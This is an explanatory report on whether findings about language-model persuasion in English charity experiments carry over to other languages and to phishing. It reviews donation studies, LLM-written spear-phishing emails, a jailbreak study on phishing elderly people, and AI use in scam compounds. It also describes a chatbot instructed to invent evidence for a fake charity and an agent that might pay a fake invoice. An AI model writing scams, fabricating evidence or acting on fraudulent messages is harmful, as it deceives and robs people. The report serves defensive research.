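# Do social-engineering safety findings from English charity settings hold in other languages and in phishing?

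## What does it mean for a social-engineering finding to transfer?

Social engineering is manipulating a person into handing over money, information or access, rather than breaking in by technical means. For example, a caller might pose as the IT department and talk an employee into reading out a password. The target can also be an AI agent, meaning a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with permission to read someone's mail, fill in forms or make payments.

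A finding transfers if it holds in a setting other than the one where it was studied. Statisticians call this external validity. Most of what researchers know about language models and manipulation comes from studies in English, and many of those studies involve requests for charitable donations that people have good reason to believe. But people encounter fraud in whatever language they speak, and much of it is phishing, where that good reason is missing or fake.

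### Phishing and safety behaviour

Definitions of social engineering vary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects definitions from many security documents in its *Glossary*, and says that they should generally not be treated as official. Several definitions in the *social engineering* entry cover only tricking someone into revealing information. The one from NIST's digital identity guidelines also includes fraud committed by gaining the victim's confidence. Only this broader definition covers a fake charity that asks for money but not a password.

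Phishing is social engineering through a message that impersonates a trusted sender, such as an email that appears to come from a bank and asks the customer to confirm an account number on a page the thief controls. One definition in NIST's *phishing* entry centres on impersonation (the perpetrator "masquerades as a legitimate business or reputable person"), while others on the same page require only deception by computer. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word pretext for the invented backstory that makes such a message look legitimate, for instance a project the recipient really is working on.

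Safety behaviour is what a model does when a user asks it to help with harm, or when someone tries to deceive it. It may refuse, comply, warn, check the story or simply act. A model asked for a fake parcel notice that collects card numbers might decline, or it might write the notice and add that it is for educational use only. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, count a phishing email with a disclaimer like that as compliance. Another team could score it differently, so a refusal rate (the share of harmful requests a model declines) means little without its scoring rule. The same is true of an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer or action. Models also over-refuse, meaning they decline legitimate requests, such as one for a real charity's fundraising letter.

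### Writer, target or detector

A language model can play three roles in a scam. It can write the message. It can be the agent that receives the message and decides whether to pay, click or reply. Or it can be the detector, which judges whether a message is a scam and leaves someone else to decide what to do. Developers often use a separate guard model for the related job of labeling messages as safe or unsafe.

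A result about a model in one role is not by itself evidence about another role, because the task and the measure both differ. When the model is a writer, researchers count refusals or, where it complies, how many people the text persuades. When it is an agent, they count harmful actions, and when it is a detector, they count missed scams and false alarms.

A model that declines every request to write a fake invoice may still pay one when it works as an agent. If its user asks it to pay this month's bills and it finds a fake invoice in the inbox, there is no harmful request to refuse. The model could pay the invoice even if it would label it as fraud when asked.

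A model's weakness in a language can protect speakers of that language when the model writes scams, but expose them when it detects scams. If a model handles Lingala badly, it writes unconvincing scams in Lingala, which gives Lingala speakers some protection, but it also misses scams that others write in Lingala. Reporting that a model is "worse in Lingala" is therefore not enough to show whether Lingala speakers are at greater risk.

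### Whose trust, and in what

It is natural to call the charity setting high-trust and phishing low-trust, but the word "trust" covers several relations that can come apart.

One factor is the recipient's trust in the sender, which a phisher steals or fakes. When Francia and colleagues asked 180 working adults in the United States what made simulated phishing emails convincing, some pointed to plausible job titles and departments, while others said they grew suspicious of a sender who had never written to them before.

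A third party can also vouch for the request. The U.S. Secret Service's *Tips for Avoiding Charity Scams* (2025) advises donors to look a charity up with a rating body such as Charity Navigator, or in the tax authority's register, before giving. This kind of vouching does not depend on how well the appeal is written. Participants in experiments get more of this assurance than people do in ordinary life. In the donation study reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), the charities were real and the research team carried out the donations, so nobody risked giving money to a scammer.

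The remaining relation is the model's trust in what its user says the text is for, which doesn't involve the recipient. A fundraiser and a fraudster can request the same letter, and Heiding and Lermen point out that malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form. The model often has little more than the user's word to go on. How readily donors believe an appeal is no evidence of how readily a model accepts a user's stated purpose.

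In a high-trust setting, the recipient has good grounds to believe the request, as when a research team presents a known charity. In a low-trust setting, the request is unsolicited and nobody vouches for it, so a careful recipient would be suspicious. The label describes the grounds for belief rather than how much trust the recipient feels, so phishing is a low-trust setting even though a good phishing email produces plenty of trust.

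### Charity appeals that are phishing

Charity and phishing settings overlap because a fake appeal that uses a real charity's identity is a form of phishing. The U.S. Secret Service lists phishing as a type of charity scam in which fraudsters use messages or websites to take card details from people who think they are donating. It adds that fake charities often choose names and websites similar to those of recognised ones. The IRS's *Keep an eye out for common charitable contributions scams* (2026) describes fake charities that collect personal information along with donations. In an alleged scheme that the FBI described in October 2023, messages directed people to a website that asked for cryptocurrency for "humanitarian" purposes and may also have carried malware.

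The FBI's complaint centre received more than 4,500 complaints in 2024 about fraudulent charities, crowdfunding accounts and disaster relief campaigns, with reported losses of about $96 million (*Beware of Charitable Fraud Related to Mass Casualty and Disaster Events*, 2025). These figures leave out victims who did not complain, and they combine impersonation with other kinds of fraud.

The mixture matters because some charity fraud involves no impersonation. Penn State Extension quotes an FBI description of organisations that do little or no work while the money goes to their founders. Such an organisation may solicit under its own name, which is still fraud, but calling it phishing stretches the term. By contrast, *Wise Giving Wednesday*, a bulletin on the charity site Give.org, describes scammers who posed on social media as immigration lawyers and nonprofits. Some reportedly used AI to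 stage hearings by video call, with people dressed as judges. The victims were immigrant families, many of whom presumably do not speak English as a first language.

Charity and phishing messages are hard to compare because they can differ in both subject and honesty. If a researcher compares a genuine donation appeal with a fake bank alert and the results differ, the researcher cannot tell which of the two caused the difference. A matched pair avoids this problem by using two test cases that differ in only one respect, such as the same donation appeal written once for a real charity and once for an invented one.

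### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language has little text and few labelled examples (texts that people have annotated with the right answer) for training and testing models, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used scale that sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes. The scale measures raw text by Wikipedia pages and labelled data by entries in two dataset catalogues.

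Class 5 contains seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese, with 2.5 billion speakers in total. Class 4 languages, such as Russian, Korean and Vietnamese, have about as much raw text as class 5 but less labelled data. Class 3 languages, such as Indonesian, Hebrew and Afrikaans, have a strong web presence but too little labelled data. Researchers have collected a small set of labelled data for class 2 languages, such as Zulu, Lao and Irish, and almost none for class 1 languages, such as Bhojpuri, Fijian and Navajo. Class 0 contains the remaining 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, which have about a billion speakers and virtually no text, labelled or raw.

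Systems perform worse in languages with little data. Amharic, which has 22 million speakers, is in class 2. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2019 test in which a multilingual system had to match English sentences with their Amharic counterparts. Its error rate was 60.7%, compared with 7.8% for Arabic, a related language with far more data. Models have improved much since then, so these figures are out of date, but they show that a language's speaker count is a poor guide to how well a system handles it.

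The cutoff for "low-resource" languages varies. Joshi and colleagues group classes 0 to 2 as having limited data or none. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) applies the label to classes 0 to 3, and argues for regrading languages by how much of their text appears in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Including class 3 adds 28 languages and 1.1 billion speakers, based on the 2020 counts.

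Papers also classify the same language differently. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) gives Telugu as an example of class 1, near the bottom of the scale. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026), a study of speech models, uses its own tiers and places Telugu above the low tier, which includes Assamese, Haitian Creole and Luganda.

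*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found no agreed definition of "low-resource". The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, but papers also cited missing software tools, a shortage of native speakers or linguists, and a lack of use in schools and government. Cherokee and Greenlandic both belong to class 1, although Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers and Greenlandic has about 50,000 and official status. Quechua, with millions of speakers, also counts as low-resource. These differences matter when estimating harm from fraud, so a claim that safety weakens "in low-resource languages" should name the languages.

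### Four ways for two settings to differ

Researchers running these experiments have raised the question of whether their findings transfer. Heiding and Lermen list English-only prompts as the first limitation of their phishing study. Caffier and colleagues note that their samples were all American, and warn that the advantage they found for AI-written donation appeals could shrink or reverse in languages with less training data.

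Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, give this worry a structure. An experiment estimates the average effect of a treatment T on an outcome Y, for a group of people P in a context c. In symbols, it is the average over P of

Y(T = 1, c) − Y(T = 0, c),

the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it. Anyone who wants to use the result elsewhere has a target in mind, with its own people, treatment, outcome and context: P\*, T\*, Y\* and c\*. The finding transfers to that target if the same conclusion holds after the substitutions. No experiment transfers to everything, so the target has to come first.

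| | From English to another language | From charity appeal to phishing |
|---|---|---|
| People | Speakers with different schooling and experience of fraud | Anyone with an inbox, instead of paid study volunteers |
| Treatment | A different text, perhaps less fluent or with a different tone | A false identity and a harmful request, instead of a real cause |
| Outcome | Replies that graders may read less reliably | A click, a password or a payment, instead of a share of bonus money |
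| Context | Different banks, charities, registers and habits of communication | An unsolicited message, instead of a study that vouches for the request |

When a study tests whether a model refuses to help with an attack, or whether the model itself can be attacked, the models tested take the place of people. A single study can differ from the target setting in several ways at once. Francia and colleagues surveyed only US workers (people), asked them what they would do rather than recording whether they clicked (outcome), and told them beforehand that the emails were simulated phishing (context). They state that their figures do not estimate real clicking.

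Whether a researcher can correct for such a gap afterwards depends on whether the feature in question varied within the study. If participants used several languages, the researcher can estimate the effect for each and reweight the results to match the target population. If everyone used English, reweighting can't help because the data contain no variation in language. The researcher must then assume that language alters the effect only through things they can measure, such as the amount of training text. On that assumption, two languages with equal amounts of text should give equal results. The assumption fails if the script or local habits of fraud also matter. As Egami and Hartman stress, randomising participants does not justify the assumption, so the researcher has to defend it using knowledge of the subject.

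It also matters how much of a finding needs to transfer. Egami and Hartman distinguish the size of an effect from its sign (direction). If the advantage of AI-written appeals is smaller in Telugu, its sign has transferred but its size has not, and if the advantage reverses, neither has. A bank that wants to forecast losses needs the size, whereas a researcher testing a theory of persuasion may need only the sign, which requires weaker assumptions. To test the sign, Egami and Hartman recommend designing the study to include several populations, treatments, outcomes or contexts. Formal analysis of external validity is rare even in political science. They found it in the main text of 11% of the experimental studies published in that field's leading American journal between 2015 and 2019.

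## What have charity experiments in English found?

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments on persuasion by language models in five areas, including charitable giving. It defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a particular direction, which covers fraud as well as honest fundraising. Charity suits researchers because they can easily record whether someone gives and how much.

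### The PersuasionForGood conversations

PersuasionForGood is a widely reused set of 1,017 typed conversations about donating, all between people, with no language model involved. To collect it, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paired up workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had one worker try to persuade the other to donate to Save the Children. The 1,285 workers first filled in questionnaires on personality, moral views, values and decision-making, because the researchers' long-term aim was a chatbot that adapts its appeal to each person.

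Roles were assigned at random. The persuader received tips on persuasion strategies with example sentences, while the other worker knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Each had to take at least ten turns. Afterwards, both workers privately entered how much they wanted to give, up to their full payment for the task. Of the workers being persuaded, 545 (54%) donated, and 424 of the persuaders (42%) also did. The average donation was $0.35.

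Wang and colleagues picked Save the Children because it is one of the best-known charities in the world, but people still asked questions. In the paper's sample conversation, the recipient asks whether this is the group that lets people sponsor a child, whether the persuader has any connection with it, and whether the money will come out of their own pay. The persuader gives the charity's web address and explains that the research team will send the money on. Wang and colleagues labelled statements that establish the charity's credentials as credibility appeals, and found that these tended to come early in the conversation.

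Persuaders could rely on a famous name and on the research team, while someone emailing a stranger normally has neither. They could also promise to match a gift, but they entered their own donation in private, so they could break that promise.

### How much does the choice of strategy matter?

Petrova, Sokol and State (*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, 2026) reanalyzed these conversations to see which strategies were associated with donations. They used three openly available language models to label all 10,600 persuader turns from a list of 41 strategies in 11 categories.

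The clearest result is that guilt, such as asking whether the other person doesn't want to help stop children dying of hunger, went with a lower donation rate. The main labelling model found guilt in 104 conversations, and 32.7% of those ended in a donation, compared with 56.0% of the other 913. The other two models found guilt in only 35 and 36 conversations, but the gap was about as large (23.0 and 23.9 percentage points). The labels are noisy. All three models agreed on just 16 guilt conversations, and an expert who checked 100 of the main model's labels confirmed 84.

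Guilt may put people off, but the persuaders chose their own words, so they could also have turned to guilt once they sensed that they were losing. The timing fits the second explanation. When guilt first appeared early in a conversation, 45.9% of recipients gave, compared with 34.3% when it first appeared in the middle and 15.6% when it first appeared late. Only the late group differed significantly from conversations without guilt after Petrova and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. However, guilt still predicted fewer donations after they adjusted for how positive and interested the recipient sounded, which supports a real effect. That adjustment is imperfect because the recipient's mood partly reflects what the persuader has already said.

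The same doubt applies to the most reliable positive result. Donations were more common with reciprocity, such as an offer to match the other person's gift, than without it (72.2% against 52.2%), but people may make such offers after the other side has shown willingness. The difference was also not significant when one of the three models did the labelling.

Strategy as a whole predicted very little. Petrova and colleagues measured this with McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares two statistical models of who donates:

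R² = 1 − ln L(strategies) / ln L(baseline)

Here L is the likelihood that each statistical model assigns to the donations people actually made, and the baseline uses only the overall donation rate. A value of 0 means knowing the strategies adds nothing, and 1 means perfect prediction. The strategy categories alone scored 0.015. Adding the recipient's sentiment and interest raised the score to 0.082, which is still low. Given one conversation that ended in a donation and one that didn't, the model based on strategy categories would rank them correctly about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

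The dollar amounts in Petrova and colleagues' paper are harder to use. It reports an average gift of $2.17, about six times the figure in the original paper. That is hard to reconcile with a cap on donations at the task payment, because the workers in the printed sample conversation treat $0.30 as the full reward. The share of people who donated matches in both papers, so the findings about whether people gave are more reliable than those about how much they gave.

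The bigger problem for studying fraud is that the conversations contain almost no threats, pressure, urgency, scarcity or pretexting. The first four together account for 0.2% of persuader turns, and the main labelling model found only one case of pretexting. The conversations therefore can't show whether these tactics work, even on people who trust the charity.

Assigning strategies at random removes the doubt about cause and effect. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) did this in two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Each participant chatted with a language model, which tried to persuade them to support one of eight real petitions or, in the control group, discussed a neutral topic. In the first experiment, the persuasive chat raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points.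 It also raised the share of a bonus that participants donated to the organisation behind the petition by 4.9 points, or about 8 pence.

The second experiment compared eight strategies, including emotional appeals, anticipated regret and plain information. All eight raised signatures, by 16.2 to 23.7 points. The differences between them were real but modest, so having the conversation mattered more than which strategy the model used.

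Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also found that the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05. That is too few versions to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result is a good reason not to treat studies of opinion as evidence about what people do with their money.

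### Models against human fundraisers

Caffier and colleagues compared donation appeals written by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, with appeals written by people. In each of two experiments, American participants saw six short posts laid out as on Twitter/X, three by the model and three by human writers. Each post asked for money for a different cancer research charity. Participants then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the six charities.

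In the first experiment, with 658 participants, the human writers were 16 students trained in behavioural science. The model's posts received 14.2% of the bonus on average, and the human posts received 12.7%. In the second experiment, with 642 participants, the human writers were 164 members of the public, and the writers of the ten most successful posts each won $10. The model's posts received 13.3%, and the human posts received 10.5%. Both differences are statistically significant but very small, with the first equal to about a seventh of a cent per post.

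All six posts competed for the same ten cents, so a stronger post could gain money at the expense of the others. The experiments therefore show which appeal raises the most when several appear on one page, but they don't show whether model-written appeals would increase giving overall.

Caffier and colleagues also tailored some posts to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, which is relevant to spear phishing. Tailored posts clearly beat generic ones only in the second experiment (13.7% of the bonus against 11.1%). In both experiments, posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader earned less than correctly tailored ones, so personalising from bad data can reduce what the sender receives.

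Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set a harder test by recruiting people who, unlike these writers, raised money for a living. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The study compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The 2,888 recipients were adults fluent in English, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. After a typed conversation, typically ten minutes long, they decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

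Recipients who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of their bonus than a control group that had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to the model gave 21.3 points more than the control group. The 14.7-point gap between the model and the canvasser (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1) is about 15 pence per person. The model persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, they no longer detected an effect of either kind of conversation.

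This is much stronger evidence than the ten-cent experiments, because it compares a model with professionals on a charity their firm knew well. But the canvassers were typing to strangers in a chat window and couldn't paste in prepared text, so the study can't show how they would have done face to face.

The reason for the model's advantage is less clear. In the same paper's earlier experiments on political opinions, the model averaged 294 words per reply, while debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition averaged 54. When the researchers limited the model to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared, which suggests that the lead came from the amount of information it provided. But they didn't repeat this restriction in the donation experiment, and the petition experiments found no sign that information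 moved people to act, so the explanation may not apply to donations.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues checked the persuaders' factual claims in the political conversations. They found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of claims that were inaccurate and the recipient's sense that the other side had lied or made things up, which is worrying for fraud.

Recipients in the donation experiments did not know whether a model had written the text they read. Caffier and colleagues cite research in which telling people that a model wrote the text reduced or reversed its advantage, while Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a study in which labels made no difference to persuasion. This disagreement matters less for fraud than for fundraising, since a fraudster has no reason to add the label.

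### A chatbot for a charity that did not exist

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to the content of a scam, in *The Bots of Persuasion*. They invented a "Wildlife Protection Foundation", described it to participants as an international organisation, and had a chatbot running on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, ask for donations to it. They instructed the chatbot to make up realistic data and stories. They used an invented charity because people may already have strong feelings about real ones.

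The 360 participants lived in the EU or the UK, were proficient in English and had given to charity before. Each chatted for three minutes with one of eight versions of the chatbot, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. The versions covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional.

The eight versions did not differ significantly in how much they raised (p = 0.07). Pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than optimistic ones, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.05). The null result is weaker evidence for one of the three traits, because only 59% of 193 people in a separate check could tell whether the chatbot was meant to be authoritative or submissive. Many participants probably never noticed the difference. Genç and colleagues also chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed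 smaller ones.

Genç and colleagues found that participants who trusted the chatbot more also gave more, about €0.97 for each extra point on the trust scale. Yet participants trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, but did not give them less money. If trust drove donations, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised less money. Perhaps generous people are also more trusting, or perhaps the pessimistic conversations led people to donate for another reason, such as wanting to feel better by helping. Genç and colleagues suggest the second explanation but did not test it.

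### Trust, money and deception in each experiment

These experiments all took place in high-trust settings, but they differ in most other respects.

| Study | Grounds for trusting the charity | Money at stake | Could the recipient reply? | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Famous charity; researchers passed on the gifts | The worker's own pay for the task | Yes, to a person | None by design, though persuaders could break their promises |
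| Caffier and colleagues | Real charities; researchers made the donations | $0.10 bonus from the researchers | No | The charities had not written the posts, and readers did not know who had |
| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues | Real organisations, presented in a paid survey | Bonus from the researchers | Yes, to a model | Petitions and organisations were real; researchers debriefed participants |
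| Genç and colleagues | The study's own description | Virtual €10 | Yes, to a model | The charity did not exist, and the model had instructions to invent evidence |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Famous charity, presented in a paid study | £1 bonus from the researchers | Yes, to a person or a model | Recipients did not know which of the two they were talking to |

No experiment here shows a model getting people to give their own money to something that doesn't exist, as a charity scam does. Only the Mechanical Turk workers gave away money they had earned for the task itself, and their persuaders were human. The one study with a false charity used virtual money.

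All of these experiments use English conversations and posts, and their participants are mostly from the United States and the UK. A separate study of charity advertisements in English and Spanish is a rare exception.

### From persuasive power to safety

These experiments measure how much a message or conversation changes donations among people who agreed to take part in a study. They don't measure safety behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model should not refuse to write an appeal for Save the Children, so writing a good one is weak evidence of what it would do for a thief. Even Genç and colleagues, whose chatbot was instructed to fabricate, set out to measure donations and perceptions rather than refusals.

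Inferring harm from a model's persuasive power takes another step. The argument is roughly that a model can raise money for a real charity, the same skills would work for a fake one, and a fraudster can get the model to use them on people who never asked to hear from it, so the model makes fraud more damaging.

Each step could fail. The model might refuse. Its skills might depend on the trust that the researchers supplied, in which case a fluent appeal from an unknown sender would raise little money. Recipients might not stay in the conversation, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues concede that long text conversations are hard to bring about outside a paid study. Someone who gives away 20 pence of a bonus after a pleasant chat may also guard their savings much more carefully.

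Another version of the inference relies less on the experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that scams have so far needed human workers, who are in limited supply, and that persuasive models could remove that limit. On this argument, a model only has to be about as good as the person who would otherwise write the messages, not better than a professional canvasser, and cheap enough to run thousands of conversations at once. How much the model outperforms canvassers then matters less than whether it refuses the task and whether people believe a request that nobody has vouched for.

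## Do people respond to phishing as they respond to a charity appeal?

Phishing emails don't have a research team vouching for them, as the requests in the donation experiments did. Recipients may also be watching for deception, perhaps because an employer has trained them to. They could lose their savings or expose an employer's files, whereas participants in the experiments stood to give up part of a small bonus.

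Phishing studies also measure a different outcome, usually clicks on a link rather than donations. A click requires no immediate payment, and someone who clicks can still close the page before typing a password. A click is therefore easier to obtain than a donation, even though the danger of phishing should make people more careful. If half the recipients of a phishing email click, that doesn't mean they trusted it as much as donors trust a charity.

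### When do people become suspicious?

Truth-default theory, which Levine introduced in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014), holds that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, the possibility of a lie does not come to mind. Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a page on his website, that this habit is useful because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time, though it also means that people occasionally believe a liar.

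*Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* (2020), by the lawyer Richard Targow, quotes Levine's 2017 list of triggers, which includes knowing that someone has a motive to lie, noticing something odd in their manner, hearing a statement already known to be false, and getting a warning from a third party. Phishing can provide several of these triggers. For example, a parcel notice looks wrong to someone who has ordered nothing, and some email systems add a warning to messages from outside the organisation.

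If Levine is right, people should respond to a phishing email much as they respond to a charity appeal until something triggers their suspicion. Suspicion should then reduce their belief but may not remove it. In his first deception experiment, published with McCornack in 1990, even the high-suspicion group leaned towards belief.

It is less clear that the theory fits email, because the argument that most people are honest is weaker when many unsolicited messages are dishonest. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare the theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account, which holds that people reason in a Bayesian way, combining what they already expect with the evidence in front of them. Someone who expects most unsolicited requests to be scams would presumably start from doubt. Levine and Street note that the two accounts lead to many of the same predictions about behaviour,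 so it can be hard to tell them apart by experiment.

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) gives the recipient a more active part, describing how consumers learn about the goals and tactics of people who try to persuade them and use that knowledge to cope. A shopper who recognises "only two left" as a sales tactic can discount it and may also think less of the seller. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of online notes on this research, people judge whether a tactic is appropriate as well as whether it works. The notes add, citing Campbell and Kirmani (2000), that whether people infer a motive to persuade depends on how easily the idea comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have free.

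A charity appeal openly tries to persuade, so donors can use what they know about persuasion from the start and still decide that the cause deserves their money. They may also reject a tactic they consider unfair, which could be one reason why appeals to guilt were associated with fewer donations in the PersuasionForGood conversations. A phishing email usually hides its purpose. A fake parcel notice, for example, looks like information, so knowing about persuasion is little help until the recipient realises that someone is trying to get something from them. A busy recipient may never realise this, but one who does should react much more strongly than a donor who has spotted a fundraising trick, because the sender is trying to steal from them.

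Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe a large body of work in consumer psychology, advertising and other fields, but its core subject is marketing. Applying it to phishing is therefore an extension, as is applying truth-default theory. Under either theory, whether charity findings transfer to phishing depends mainly on whether the recipient becomes suspicious. A charity experiment that gives nobody a reason for suspicion can't show how people respond once they are suspicious.

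### What would a rise in donations mean for clicks?

An effect can differ in size between charity appeals and phishing even if suspicion plays no part, because mass phishing usually starts from a much lower success rate than a donation study. In an invented example, a better-written charity appeal raises the share of people who donate from 50% to 60%, and a phisher then makes the same improvement to an email that 5% of recipients click.

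One way to carry the effect over is through the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

When the donation rate rises from 50% to 60%, the odds of a donation rise from 0.5/0.5 = 1 to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5. A 5% click rate has odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.079, which is a click rate of 0.079/1.079, or about 7.3%. The odds ratio that added 10 percentage points to donations adds only 2.3 points to clicks, though that is still 23,000 extra clicks per million emails.

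Using the odds ratio is an assumption. If the better writing multiplied the click rate by 1.2, as it did the donation rate, clicks would rise to 6%. If it added the same 10 percentage points, they would rise to 15%. The charity experiment can't show which of the three calculations fits phishing, although clicks rise under all three.

Suspicion can also change the direction of the effect. Suppose the improvement is to add personal details, and these make a third of recipients so suspicious that they never click. If the other two-thirds click at the improved rate of 7.3%, the overall rate is about 4.9%, so the phisher gains nothing. If half the recipients become suspicious, the rate falls to 3.7%. A charity experiment in which the same details aroused no suspicion would have shown only the benefit.

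Some phishing starts from a click rate above 5%, however. About 11% of the older adults in Heiding and Lermen's study clicked, and emails tailored to the recipient can get a much higher rate. When the starting rate is close to 50%, an odds ratio of 1.5 again raises it by about 10 percentage points.

### Personal details in phishing emails

The highest click rates come from *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, a 2026 journal article by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues. They recruited 101 people through university campuses and mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The sign-up form mentioned "targeted marketing emails" but did not mention phishing or say that the researchers would record clicks. Participants learned this afterwards. The researchers assigned them at random to four kinds of email.

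| Email | What the writer knew about the recipient | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Real spam, reworded to pass spam filters | Little more than a link to a university | 12% |
| Written by human experts | Where and what the person studied or worked on | 54% |
| Written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A profile compiled from the web, with details such as recent projects | 54% |
| Written by the same model, with human corrections | The same kind of profile, checked by a person | 56% |

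The experts' email appeared to come from a respected researcher and offered a limited number of places on a project. An AI agent searched the web to build a profile of each recipient for the model's emails, and 88% of the profiles were accurate.

These results show that a well-made spear phishing email can get about half of such a group to click. They are weaker evidence that the model writes as well as an expert. With about 25 people in each group, each click rate above 50% has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The model also had more information than the experts used, so the click rates could be equal even if writing skill differed. The jump from 12% doesn't measure the effect of personal details alone, because the spam's whole content was different from that of the other emails.

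The participants in Heiding and colleagues' study had also signed up to receive emails, so they had some reason to expect a message from a stranger. The links led to a harmless survey, so nobody had to decide whether to enter a password. Both features make the study less like real phishing and a little more like the charity experiments.

Francia and colleagues examined the personal details more closely by having each of 180 participants judge emails that GPT-4o wrote at four levels of detail. At the first level, GPT-4o had only the person's workplace. The second level added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker's name and a shared project.

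Across 1,436 ratings, participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time at the first level, 36.4% at the second, 36.3% at the third and 43.0% at the fourth. Only the fourth level differed clearly from the first, with an odds ratio of 2.29 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.43). The percentages give a smaller odds ratio, about 1.6. The larger ratio describes the change for a given participant, and it is larger because some participants were much more willing to click than others. The smaller ratio is the appropriate one for forecasting clicks across a whole workforce.

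Participants' explanations show that extra detail can backfire when it doesn't fit the recipient. Of 329 comments about whether a message fitted the person's work, two-thirds counted in the message's favour and one-third against it. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans because they didn't write any, and a statement the recipient knows to be false is one of Levine's triggers. People have fewer chances to catch such a mistake in a charity appeal, since it doesn't need to include details about their work.

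Other features raised suspicion. About three-quarters of the comments on the requested action were negative, often because the email asked for passwords or sensitive documents. Comments on the channel were also mostly negative (58 of 62). One participant, for instance, would normally look for a document in Microsoft Teams rather than click an emailed link. People were split almost evenly on urgency, with some taking a deadline as a sign that the message was real and others taking it as a warning.

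Participants chose to open the link in 36.9% of all responses, although they knew that every email was simulated phishing. This resembles Levine's finding that suspicion does not completely eliminate belief, but the participants were answering a hypothetical question and may have ignored what they knew.

Reporting also became less common as the emails became more personal. Among responses that rejected the link, the share that would report the email fell from 37% at the first level to 28% at the fourth, while the share that would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If employees did the same at work, more personal emails would be less likely to prompt a warning to colleagues. Donation experiments have no equivalent harm, because one person's refusal to give does not protect anyone else.

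### Scams that build trust over weeks

Charity findings are most likely to transfer to long scams, which build the trust that an ordinary phishing email lacks. In romance baiting, a fraudster befriends someone online, talks to them for weeks or months, and then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. By then the victim may trust the fraudster more than most donors trust a fundraiser.

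In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues studied how these scams work. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims, focusing on guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The insiders were 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work, and 30 people in more senior or specialised roles, such as managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

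In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and gaining their trust through typed conversation. Senior staff took over to extract the money. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT daily for tasks such as polishing messages, translating and drafting replies. None described a scam that ran from start to finish without people. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model.

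The scammers also have ways of dealing with suspicion. One victim told the researchers about refusing to invest at first because it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort and suggested that the victim instead help manage the scammer's account and choose how much to invest. Scammers also let victims withdraw real money early on, which is the kind of evidence a careful person would ask for.

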